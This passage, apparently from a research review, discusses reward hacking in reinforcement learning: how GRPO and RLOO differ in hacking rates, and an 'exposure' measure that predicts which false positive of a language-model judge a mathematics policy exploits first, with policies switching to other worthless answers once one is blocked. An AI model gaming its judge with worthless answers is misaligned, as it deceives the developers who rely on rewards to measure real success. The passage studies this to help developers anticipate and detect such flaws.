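That is plausible, but the comparison changes both the task and the judge. The same VLM checked the visual details during training and measured the hacking afterwards, so the policy may partly have learned to satisfy its evaluator. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a VLM's biases may have affected their hacking rates, which they didn't check with large-scale human labelling.

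The rate of hacking also depended on the learning algorithm. Under a deliberately exploitable reward, training with GRPO led to hacking in 48 to 53 per cent of answers, compared with 67 to 68 per cent for RLOO, a similar algorithm. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt, then divides the difference by the spread of the group's rewards. Yao and colleagues think this division weakens the effect of very large rewards, so the policy takes longer to discover the exploit.

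### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict hacking before training began. Their policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter language model solving mathematics problems, and their judges were language models that compared its answers with the correct ones. The judges were known to accept 14 kinds of worthless answer to varying degrees. For each kind, Lyu and colleagues multiplied the number of answers per training step by how often the starting policy produced that kind and how often the judge accepted it:

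$$\text{exposure} = 256 \times \text{frequency} \times \text{FPR}$$

Exposure is the expected number of undeserved rewards per step. A worthless answer that makes up 4 per cent of the output and fools the judge 30 per cent of the time has an exposure of 3.1. One that makes up 0.3 per cent and fools the judge 90 per cent of the time has an exposure of 0.7, so the policy should discover the first one sooner.

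In the main experiment, hacking occurred in 12 of 36 runs. The kind of answer with the highest exposure took hold first in all 12. The kind with the highest FPR took hold first in only 6, and the kind the policy produced most often did so in only 2.

The judges' ordinary accuracy did not predict which of them policies would exploit. Of two closely related judges, one was 97.9 per cent accurate and the other 93.3 per cent. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one, because the more accurate judge was easier to fool with worthless answers.

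Hacking occurred only on hard problems, and the reason lies in the way GRPO scales rewards. In a group of eight answers of which the judge accepts a share $q$, each accepted answer pushes the policy with a strength of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

The vulnerable judges accepted about 20 per cent of answers to hard problems and 64 per cent of answers to easy ones, which gives strengths of about 1.9 and 0.7. An undeserved reward therefore has much more influence when real successes are rare. But the hard and easy problems came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

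Lyu and colleagues had to make the worthless answers more common by adding them to an earlier round of finetuning. Without this step, such answers made up only 19 of 174,760 samples, and no hacking developed within 300 steps. In the main experiment they replaced about a quarter of the finetuning examples, which is far more than a developer would expect to find by accident. In six further runs they replaced only 3 to 4 per cent, and exposure again identified the flaw that the policy exploited first every time. All the evidence comes from one small policy and a known list of flaws.

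Robots may not need such help, because plausible failures are already common. Luo and colleagues' starting policy opened the wrong drawer in about one in seven attempts. A developer can estimate a VLM judge's exposure to such failures by recording the starting policy's attempts, sorting the failures by kind, and counting how often each kind occurs and how often the VLM accepts it. This takes more labelling than measuring a single false-positive rate, but it shows which false positives the policy could learn from.

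The estimate applies only to the first flaw that the policy exploits. In several of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the policy later switched to another kind of worthless answer that the judge accepted more often. Blocking the first flaw didn't help much. In the two runs where the researchers made the judge reject the answer that had originally taken over, a different one took over after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.
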